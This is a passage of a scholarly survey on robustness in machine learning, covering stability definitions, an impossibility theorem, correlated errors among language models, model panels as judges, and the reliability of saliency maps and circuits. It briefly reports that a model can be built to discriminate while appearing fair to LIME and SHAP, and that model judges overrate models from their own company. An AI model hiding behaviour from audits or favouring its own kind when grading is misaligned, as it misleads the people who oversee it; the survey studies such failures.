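Freiesleben and Grote say that the user has to choose the domain and the tolerance, and that the right choice depends on the context. A universal domain would make little sense, because every model does badly on some distribution. The user also has to choose the distance. An ordinary distance counts improvements as changes, so a classifier whose accuracy rose from 90% to 97% on a better scanner would fail a 5-point tolerance. A hospital would presumably want to count only losses in accuracy. The definition therefore lists what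 the user has to specify, but it does not remove the vagueness.

The checklist is useful for reading laws. Tamponi and colleagues build on it by separating what must stay stable from what the system must withstand, and find that the EU's AI Act specifies neither. Technical standards are supposed to fill these gaps, but by 2025 the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted was the ISO/IEC survey of methods for neural networks.

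They show with examples that no general standard could make these choices well. A filter that selects safe videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A system that detects shoplifters may be allowed more false alarms if it catches most thieves, so the two need different targets. A medical scanner also has to handle other kinds of change, such as differences in the patient's size and the radiation dose. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms, separate standards for each field, and a repository of tests to which companies can add. Experts in each field would then make the choices in public, and a company could not pick whichever test its product passes, though the choices would still not be objective.

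The definition is less helpful in resolving the conflict between the two regulators. Its formula directly fits the rule that accuracy may fall by at most 10 points, but not the rule that accuracy must be at least 79% on shifted data, which sets a minimum rather than a limit on change. To express that minimum as a limit on change, the regulator would have to allow model A to fall 16 points from its 95%, but model B only 6 points from its 85%. Alternatively, the target could be whether a model reaches 79%, which must not change from yes to no. But a model that never reaches 79% would then also count as stable, and would pass unless the regulator added a separate requirement for familiar data. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues more generally that measuring robustness through accuracy lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes a different metric.

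### Whether the definition captures agreement

The definition seems at first to cover the agreement sense too. In the example of the three thermometers in the bath, the target is the reading, the modifier is the type of thermometer, the domain is mercury, alcohol and electronic thermometers, and the tolerance is half a degree. All three read 50 °C, so the reading is robust to the type of thermometer.

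But suppose the three instruments differ only in their casings and all contain the same faulty electronic probe. They also agree, and the formula gives the same result, even though three copies of one probe provide no more evidence than a single reading. The two cases differ in what the instruments would probably have shown if the water had not been at 50 °C, and the definition does not take this into account.

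Freiesleben and Grote's definition unites the two senses only in part. It describes a pattern they share, in which one thing stays stable while another varies, but omits what makes that pattern count as evidence. This is not a failure by their own standard, since they wrote the definition for machine learning and suggest only that it might partly suit other fields.

The missing part also matters for trained models. Suppose the hospital's classifier keeps its accuracy on scanners B and C. If B and C leave different marks on their images from the original scanner, this is evidence that the classifier does not rely on the original scanner's marks. But if all three scanners come from one manufacturer and print the same label in the corner, the classifier could be reading the label every time. As in Schupbach's account of robustness analysis, the domain has to include a change that would have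 exposed the rival explanation.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes a similar use of instability as evidence. In its example, a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor begins to suspect that the student has memorized the answers or cheated, because either would explain the results better than a real grasp of arithmetic. Critics of language models argue in the same way when a model solves a problem but fails after a small change in wording. Failure after a trivial change is stronger evidence than failure after a change that makes the problem harder, because a system with the ability would be less likely to fail after the trivial change.

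### Four principles that cannot all hold

Hornischer starts from Freiesleben and Grote's definition but asks whether any precise notion of robustness could do everything people want from it. The simplest version of the result is the argument about turning a 2 into a 3 through a chain of similar images.

The chain doesn't have to be long. If the path from the 2 to the 3 has a length of 10 and ε is 0.1, then 101 equal steps are enough. Stored images change in tiny jumps rather than continuously, but the argument still works as long as each image is similar to the next. Every image along the way must also be realistic, meaning that the model should be able to handle it. This is plausible for handwriting, since people produce all kinds of shapes between a 2 and a 3, but less so for printed digits in a single typeface.

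The main theorem drops the assumption about chains and does not depend on any particular measure of similarity. For a language model, two inputs might be similar if they mean the same thing. Hornischer does not define trustworthy behaviour either, but proposes four principles it should satisfy. In the table, a model shows a behaviour "robustly" for an image if it shows the behaviour for all similar images.

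| Principle | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factivity | If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour | If all images similar to this one get a "2", so does this one |
| Robustness | If a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it does so robustly | If this image gets a "2", so do all similar images |
| Countermodels | If a trustworthy behaviour is ever absent, it is robustly absent somewhere | A clear 7 does not get a "2", and neither does any image similar to it |
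| Moore-closure | If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is not being open to a trick that produces it | If "2" is trustworthy, so is the model's resistance to tricks that produce a "2" |

Hornischer supports the second principle by comparing trustworthy behaviour with knowledge. Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. The person's belief is true, but most philosophers would not call it knowledge, because looking a minute earlier would have produced a false belief. Similarly, a model that recognizes a stop sign but would fail if someone added a sticker is correct by luck.

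 Call an image borderline if it does not get a "2" but some similar image does. The proof shows that no borderline images can exist:

1. Suppose that there is one. The model can then be open to a trick that produces a "2".
2. By Moore-closure, resistance to such tricks is a trustworthy behaviour, and it is absent for this image.
3. By Countermodels, this resistance must be robustly absent for some image t. By Factivity, t is therefore borderline, and so is every image similar to t.
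4. Borderline images never get a "2", so no image similar to t gets one.
5. But t is borderline, so some image similar to t does get a "2", which is a contradiction.

Under the Robustness principle, if an image gets a "2", every image similar to it must also get a "2", and so must every image similar to those. The model therefore cannot have a boundary between images that get a "2" and similar images that do not.

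Hornischer adapted the proof from a paradox that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Suppose people could know every truth. If it is raining and nobody knows it, then someone could know that "it is raining and nobody knows it". But that person would know that it is raining, so "nobody knows it" would be false. Borderline images play the same role in Hornischer's proof as unknown truths do in Fitch's.

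Countermodels is the easiest principle to doubt. It is plausible for the answer "2", since a good classifier should firmly reject a clear 7. But step 3 applies it to resistance to tricks, where it requires a borderline image whose similar images are all borderline too, and a classifier can be good without such an image. Dropping Countermodels is not enough, though. If similarity means being closer than a fixed ε, it is symmetric, so a borderline image that is similar to one that robustly gets a "2" must also get a "2". The Robustness principle alone then rules out borderline images, and the only remedy is to change what "robustly" means.

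### Three ways to define "robustly"

Uniform robustness keeps the fixed ε, so the model must give the same label to every image in a cluster, a group of images that small steps can connect. The model can still classify both digits correctly if the 2s and the 3s form separate clusters, but not if a cluster contains both.

Non-uniform robustness requires only that each image have some safe distance of its own. It avoids the choice between the L2 and L∞ norms, because an image with a safe distance on one has a safe distance on the other. If a model reports a stop sign whenever its score exceeds 0.9, only a score of exactly 0.9 is borderline, so no range of scores consists entirely of borderline cases. Countermodels therefore fails for resistance to tricks, but this is a minor problem. The larger problem is that nearly every neural network meets this definition, even a badly trained one. Setting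 a minimum safe distance would exclude the bad ones, but it would also bring back uniform robustness.

Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, keep the non-uniform approach but replace the ordinary notion of nearness between images. People would label the training examples in more detail and mark those that the classifier must recognize robustly, such as clear stop signs, while they could accept mistakes on signs in extremely poor weather. The regions that must be stable would depend on these labels instead of pixel distances. This fits human judgement better, but it leaves the difficult part to the people who write the labels. Also, describing the regions in a logic does not ensure that a trained network will be stable within them.

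Probabilistic robustness requires only that most similar images get the same answer. Adding a clear 7 to a small example of Hornischer's shows how this avoids the theorem. Suppose the model answers "2" only for the clear 2, the threshold is two thirds, and each row gives the chances of drawing each image when sampling near the first one:

| Sampling near | Clear 2 | Scribble | Clear 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
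| Clear 2 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Scribble | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Clear 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The model robustly answers "2" for the clear 2 and robustly does not answer "2" for the clear 7. The scribble is borderline, but no row gives it more than 50%, so no image is robustly borderline. Countermodels again fails only where the failure hardly matters.

This version has other problems. Factivity can fail, because a model may label most images near a given one "2" without labelling that image "2". Two behaviours may also each be robust without being robust together. With a threshold of 70%, each might persist in 80% of similar cases, but both together in only 60%. Most importantly, an attacker does not sample at random. A model that classifies 99% of nearby images correctly may be safe against rain on the lens, but someone who searches for the remaining 1% can still fool it.

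Freiesleben and Grote's formula can express both the impossible requirement and achievable ones. If the target is the model's answer, the domain is every change smaller than ε and the tolerance is zero, then requiring robustness for every realistic image leads to Hornischer's problem. If the target is instead the share of test images that survive an attack, a model can meet the requirement and still have a boundary between 2s and 3s. A standards body could specify every part of the formula precisely and still write a rule that, for handwritten digits, only a classifier that gives every image the same answer could satisfy.

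## Agreement among separately trained models

Stability tests examine one trained model at a time, but machine learning researchers also compare models and trust an answer more when several models produce it. Scientists do the same with computer simulations. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* lists robustness analysis as one of four sources of evidence that an opaque simulation is reliable. The other three are checks of the code and its output, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

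Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of an epidemic. One represents individual Italians and their contacts. The other divides the map into cells, assigns each cell to the nearest airport, and assumes that people of the same age mix evenly. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second infected 5 to 10% more of the population. They take the agreement as a good reason to believe the predicted timing. But the modellers had given both simulations the same initial conditions, so a wrong estimate of the first infections could have shifted both peaks together.

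Durán and Formanek follow Weisberg in asking for changes to a model's structure, not just new parameters or initial conditions. The easiest way to vary a trained model is to change the random seed, the number that fixes a network's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the training examples. A new seed hardly counts by their standard, because the networks still have the same design and learn from the same data. A structural change would be a different design, different data or a different developer. Because trained networks are opaque, researchers also have to look for the shared core in how the networks were made.

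### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Comparing two networks is informative even when they differ only in their random seed. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers and compared their answers on new images. The networks in a pair disagreed on about as many images as each of them got wrong, so someone could estimate the error rate from their disagreement, without any labels for the new images. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported the same pattern in 2020 for networks with separate training sets. Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly held even when both networks learned from the same images. The table shows averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

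| What differed within a pair | Error | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training images and initial parameters | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial parameters only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The two columns could have been very different. Two networks that each have an error rate of 34% could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or they could err on entirely different images and disagree on 68% of all images.

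When disagreement equals error, the networks must share many of their mistakes. Suppose two classifiers choose between two answers and each is wrong in 10% of cases. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. If they disagree in only 10%, those cases account for 10 of their combined 20 percentage points of error. The other 10 points come from the 5% of cases where both are wrong.

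| | Independent errors | Disagreement equals error | Identical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They disagree | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Both are wrong | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| They agree | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% | 10% |

Agreement still helps in the middle column, since an agreed answer is wrong 5.6% of the time, compared with 10% for a single classifier's answer. But someone who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four.

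Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two networks disagree equals, on average, the error rate of a single network, provided that the networks a training procedure can produce are collectively calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that of the images that 90% of these networks would label "cat" and 10% "dog", 90% really show cats and 10% show dogs. Two networks picked at random disagree on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of these images. A single network also mistakes a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat on 18% of them, because the true labels are distributed like the answers of one more network.

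Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this reasoning is circular in practice. Calibration depends on the right answers, so checking it on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration does not carry over from familiar data, so it cannot be assumed without checking. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10, and calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. It was worse still on a collection that included images from another source. The gap between error and disagreement nevertheless levelled off, so the relationship between the two seems more dependable than the explanation based on calibration.

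The estimate fails when a shift misleads both networks in the same way. Suppose two classifiers each misdiagnose 10% of X-rays and disagree on 10%. A new hospital prints a mark on a fifth of its X-rays, and the mark leads both to the same wrong diagnosis. Each classifier's error rate rises to 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28%, while their disagreement falls to 8%. Jiang and colleagues also saw failures under some shifts, such as those between photographs and sketches.

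Later methods used other signals. According to Kirsch and Gal, Garg and colleagues (2022) set a confidence threshold using labelled familiar data, then estimated a model's error from how many of its answers fell below that threshold. This worked better than disagreement but also got worse under larger shifts.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) find only a lower bound on the errors that two language models share. They show both models pairs of claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", one of which must be false. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their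 written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which someone without labels can't distinguish from a correct verdict. The check therefore works worst for models that have learned to be consistent.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models from different companies differ in more than their random seeds. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they also make different mistakes. They compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if both had picked a wrong option at random. On the second, the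 figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and design.

Such overlaps distort evaluations in which one model grades another. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company.

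Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all mistakes and the others 15% each, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option in 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² ≈ 54% of the cases where both are wrong. An observed rate of 60% would then be much less surprising.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each answer option its own difficulty. The excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But this correction can hide real dependence. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated, because any question they all missed counted as hard. The correlation appeared once the analysis included other companies'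 models. On the leaderboard of mostly open models, some clusters remained after the correction, and they matched the models' origins better than their subject strengths. Jo and colleagues accept this as evidence of some real dependence. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation.

Someone deciding only whether to believe an agreed answer can partly ignore this dispute. Suppose two models always get the easy half of questions right, and each errs independently on 20% of the hard half. Each model is then wrong on 10% of all questions, but both are wrong on 2%, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all questions. Difficulty alone therefore raises the chance that an agreed answer is wrong from 1.2% to 2.4%. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since a more varied set of models would help if the problem is shared training,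 whereas hard questions may need a human check.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts k votes with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent votes:

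k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%.

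Some of the other 29 may not be clear mistakes. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from the ones people disagreed on most, and a minority reading of an ambiguous sentence can be defensible. But sorting the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, and sorting them into ten levels explained 14%.

A majority vote can do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although the best model scored 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

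Correlations between pairs of models can also be a poor guide to how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each err half the time, and every pair is wrong together 25% of the time, as independence would predict. All three might still be wrong together in 25% of cases, or never. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have got those problems right. Chen predicted a rate of 2.3% from the correlations between pairs, though with so few shared failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

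### What shared developers and shared data contribute

Using models from different companies has only a small measured benefit, which suggests that shared developers are not the main cause of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on the other. Having the same basic design, which they could check only on the first leaderboard, added 7.6 points. Chen and Gorbett and colleagues compared models within and across families. For the figures below, Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity.

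| Measure | Same family | Different families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen: error correlation, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: error correlation, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: error correlation, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: false claims both accept, first type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Gorbett and colleagues: error correlation, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
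| Gorbett and colleagues: false claims both accept, second type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation every time but had little effect on how often both models accepted a false claim. That rate, which ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, also depends on each model's accuracy. A user may therefore gain more from a more accurate second model than from one made by a different company.

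The effect of shared training data is harder to determine. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the "component sharing hypothesis" to Bommasani and colleagues (2022), who studied whether systems built from the same parts exclude the same people. The comparisons between model families don't isolate the effect of shared data, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

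The CIFAR-10 networks trained on entirely separate images disagreed on about 35% of new images, while those trained on the same images disagreed on about 31%, at nearly the same error rate. Sharing the exact training images therefore reduced disagreement, but only modestly. The separate images still came from one collection, so this doesn't measure the effect of a shared source. A comparable experiment for language models would be to train the same design on text from different sources and count the mistakes the models still share.

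Researchers can partly rule out leaked answers, which are one kind of data overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. The average correlation between the models was still 0.78 without the questions whose answers might have been in the training data. The models might still have learned the same mistaken expectations from the same news and commentary.

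In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) look for useful differences between models without asking where they come from. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to measure how much structure two models' responses share. If the responses have many patterns in common, the compressor can store them together in much less space than separately. They repeated the measurement on scrambled text to correct for length and character frequency.

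On all ten sets of test questions, models whose responses shared less structure chose the same wrong answer less often, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once structure was held fixed. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen for structural variety produced about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by other groups of similar accuracy. The gain is modest, but choosing models this way requires no labelled questions.

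### Asking one model many times

Repeated answers from a single model provide the weakest kind of agreement, because they all come from the same parameters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The correlation was 0.591 between answers from different models and 0.906 between answers from the same model. By the formula for Kohli's panel, 30 answers from different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and 30 from the same model to only about 1.1.

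One model's answers to each question varied almost independently around its typical answer. Averaging them removes this variation but leaves the error in the typical answer, just as averaging repeated weighings on one bathroom scale leaves the scale's own error.

For questions with a few possible answers, a majority vote among a model's samples strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, the majority of 11 samples is right 75% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, that falls to 25%. Disagreement between samples is still a useful warning, since when a question has one right answer, at least one of the conflicting answers must be wrong.

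Experimenters can also create dependence by accident. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, detected no tendency for a model's answers to particular questions to be right or wrong together when the model answered each question independently. The tendency appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

### Whether models converge because they track reality

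Models might also agree in how they organize information internally. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and researchers can check whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026). They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows. Their evidence was that more capable models have more similar representations, even when one model processes images and the other text. This argument from agreement needs the models to really agree, and it needs a reason to think that reality explains their agreement better than the alternatives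 do.

Gröger and colleagues questioned the first part in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). A model's size can inflate similarity scores, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, so the team compared the scores with those for randomly matched inputs. After this correction, measures of the overall arrangement of inputs largely stopped rising with model size, but measures of whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks continued to rise. For example, two large models might both place wolves next to huskies but differ in how far they place both from ships. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) asks whether the two sides conflict only because they use different criteria for similarity.

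The second part faces the rival explanation that similar designs and shared data make the networks alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612), on a scale where 1 means identical structure. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and the statistics of shared data. The comparison shows that design alone can make networks similar, but it doesn't show why trained networks are similar, because training might remove one kind of similarity and add another. It also uses one of the overall measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable for tracking convergence.

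Agreement between image and text models rules out some rival explanations, such as a quirk of English grammar, but it could still come from shared human choices, because people tend to photograph and write about the same things. If most pictures and stories put cows in fields, both kinds of model could place cows near grass without having learned much about cows. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations and what reality is like remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that measured similarity depends on both the models and the inputs researchers choose for the comparison.

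Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models choose the same wrong answers more often, which would be odd if models agreed only because they track reality. But some of the answers marked wrong may be right. When the answer key is wrong, good models will agree with each other and disagree with the key, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* lists faulty keys among the possible causes of shared error. Experts could recheck the questions on which the best models agree with each other but not with the key.

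A more direct test would use a subject on which popular writing is often mistaken but good measurements exist. Researchers could train some models on the writing and others on the measurements. If the text models came to resemble the measurement models as they grew, that would be evidence that models agree because they reflect the same reality. If the text models became more like each other but kept the popular mistake, that would be evidence that they agree because they share training data.

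## Agreement among methods for explaining a model

When several models agree, comparing their answers often can't show whether they are right or share a mistake. Researchers may learn more by studying how one model reaches its answers. They have many methods for this but rarely know the right explanation in advance. They therefore often judge an explanation by whether it is stable and whether other methods confirm it.

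### Importance scores and circuits

A feature attribution method gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. For an X-ray, the scores form a picture called a saliency map, which might highlight a patch of lung or a hook at the edge of the image. For a loan application, they form a list with one number for income, one for savings and so on.

The scores depend on what the method compares the input with. Suppose a loan model adds half a point for every thousand euros of income, and an applicant earns 40,000 euros. Compared with an income of zero, the applicant's income contributes +20 points. Compared with an average income of 60,000 euros, it contributes −10. Both scores are correct answers to different questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method relies on choices of this kind.

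Methods also differ in the size of the change they measure. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and then flattens. At x = 1 its value is 0.993, but its slope is only 0.034. A method that uses only this slope therefore rates the input as nearly irrelevant. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope from 0 to 1 and attributes the full 0.993 to the input.

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly produces a certain behaviour. One such behaviour is continuing "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". To find the components responsible, researchers run the model on this sentence and on a corrupted version with other names, then copy one component's activity from the corrupted run into the original one. If the model becomes less likely to answer "Anna", that component matters. Researchers can test the connections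 between components, called edges, in the same way. GPT-2 small, an old and fairly small model, has 32,491 edges, so programs usually estimate their effects and keep only the most important edges.

### Two criteria for trusting an explanation

A method may give stable explanations when the input or the model changes slightly, and different methods may agree about the same model. The first property is robustness in the stability sense, with the explanation as the target in Freiesleben and Grote's definition, and the second is robustness in the agreement sense. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, draw on Levins and later philosophers to turn these properties into two criteria, each with two halves:

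| Criterion | Same or similar cases | Clearly different cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation method robustness (one method) | The method gives similar explanations | The method gives different explanations |
| Explanatory robustness (several methods) | The methods give the same explanation | The methods do not give the same explanation |

For two methods X and X̂ and a prediction z, they write the first half of explanatory robustness as

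d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

Here φ converts one method's output into the other's format, for example a list of scores into a map. The distance between the explanations is d, and ε is the tolerance. Schuster and Boge require each method to meet the first criterion before its agreement with others counts, because several unreliable methods might agree by accident.

Older research on saliency maps shows why the second half of each criterion is necessary. A program that outlined the objects in a photograph would give very stable maps without using the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests for saliency methods. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones and checked whether the map changed. They did this for the whole network, for more and more layers, and for single layers. In the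 second, they shuffled the labels before training.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), methods such as guided backpropagation had done well on other measures but produced maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. Like the jammed thermometer's reading, these maps stayed the same when they should have changed. Schuster and Boge take the results to count against most saliency maps, but Sarpong and Commey list only guided backpropagation and one related method as clear failures. Several others passed, including Integrated Gradients. Passing shows that a map depends on what the network has learned, but not that it describes this correctly.

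The criteria can also reject a correct explanation. If a pneumonia classifier relies on the same hook in every X-ray, a good method should give the same explanation every time, which violates the demand for different explanations of different cases. Schuster and Boge offer a weaker version that requires only that such repetition be rare, with exceptions where the user knows that explanations should match. But to apply the exception here, the user would already have to know about the hook, which the explanation was meant to reveal.

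### What agreement between methods can show

In practice, the methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four datasets and eight models in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They also interviewed practitioners, 84% of whom had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey report that the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order.

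Methods may agree because they perform the same calculation. For some simple networks, layer-wise relevance propagation gives exactly the same scores as multiplying each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. In those networks, agreement between the two methods is no additional evidence that the scores are correct.

Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, are less closely related but can still share an error. Both change parts of the input and watch the output, and many of the altered inputs are unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience. Slack and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey describe, showed that someone can build a model that discriminates against real people but gives unbiased results on such inputs. Either method can then make the model look fair. By Schupbach's test, a third method would be useful if it made only realistic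 changes, because it could reveal the discrimination.

Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods disagree less about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This might make the model simpler and so leave the methods less to disagree about. But the training rewards agreement whether or not the explanations are right, so the resulting agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement that nobody trained for.

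If several sound methods agree that the classifier relies on the hook, this is evidence about the classifier, not evidence that hooks cause pneumonia. Schuster and Boge note that researchers sometimes use explanations to find patterns in the data rather than to understand the model. Those researchers also need evidence that the model has learned a real relationship. The scores can suggest a possible cause, which an experiment can then test.

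Researchers can sometimes check claims about the model against a known answer, as well as by agreement among methods. Such cases are exceptions to Schuster and Boge's claim that, because nobody knows the right answer, consistency is generally the only way to make explanations more trustworthy. Sarpong and Commey describe a test by Bastings and colleagues, who planted shortcuts in text data. One could, for example, add a nonsense word to every positive film review, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and see which methods rank that word among the most important. This is calibration, like checking a balance with a standard weight, although a method that finds a planted word may still miss subtler patterns.

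### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested the stability of a widely used family of circuit-finding programs. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters. The models had to name the right person, as in the example of Anna and Ben, match a verb to its subject, or give a year later than one in the prompt. The researchers drew 100 new samples from each set of examples, repeating some examples and leaving out others, and searched for a circuit each time.

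Méloux and colleagues compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, two circuits of 25 edges that share 18 have an index of 18/32, or 0.56. The average index was also 0.56 when they resampled the data, compared with 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts and 0.79 when they used new sets of examples. They tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is above 0.8.

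Part of the variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, exact measurements of an edge's effect often had a standard deviation across inputs of about half the average effect. With a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Averaging over 100 examples would reduce even that variation to an error of about 10%, but the program then keeps only the edges that score above a cut-off. An edge just above the cut-off in one sample can fall just below it in the next, so small errors in the scores can produce large differences between circuits.

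The choice of settings mattered even more. On the task about years, six of seven versions of the analysis gave circuits that disagreed with the Llama model about equally often, on 19% or 20% of examples. Yet one of these circuits had 10 edges and another had 28, and they shared only three. The other two tasks are harder to interpret because the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of examples, and it is not surprising that circuits differ when they fail to reproduce the model's behaviour.

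### Running every reasonable analysis

An analyst who reports one circuit has usually made many choices that another competent analyst might have made differently. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible options at each step, run every combination, and report all the results. For example, three ways to handle outliers, two ways to measure the outcome and four sets of control variables produce 24 analyses. Steegen and colleagues proposed the method in psychology in 2016, after other psychologists had shown that undisclosed flexibility in data analysis could make almost anything look statistically significant.

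Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied it to circuits in GPT-2 small for the task of naming the right person. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to estimate edge importance, disable a component, corrupt the sentence and score a circuit. One published method for estimating importance crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Only 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the rules set in advance.

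The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, so Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement that a company might file. Each statement specified whether the behaviour arose mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components were involved. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, that many components mainly in early layers were responsible, came from 41% of the analyses. The second most common, that a few components mainly in late layers were responsible, came from 28%.

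The rate of conflict between pairs of analyses can make disagreement look greater than it is. If ten analyses split six to four, 53% of all pairs conflict. If 90 out of 100 agree, 18% still do. Mahale therefore also set a simpler standard, under which a claim is fit to file only if at least 80% of the analyses support it. No version of the statement met this standard. The closest, a very coarse version meant for people affected by a decision, had 73% support.

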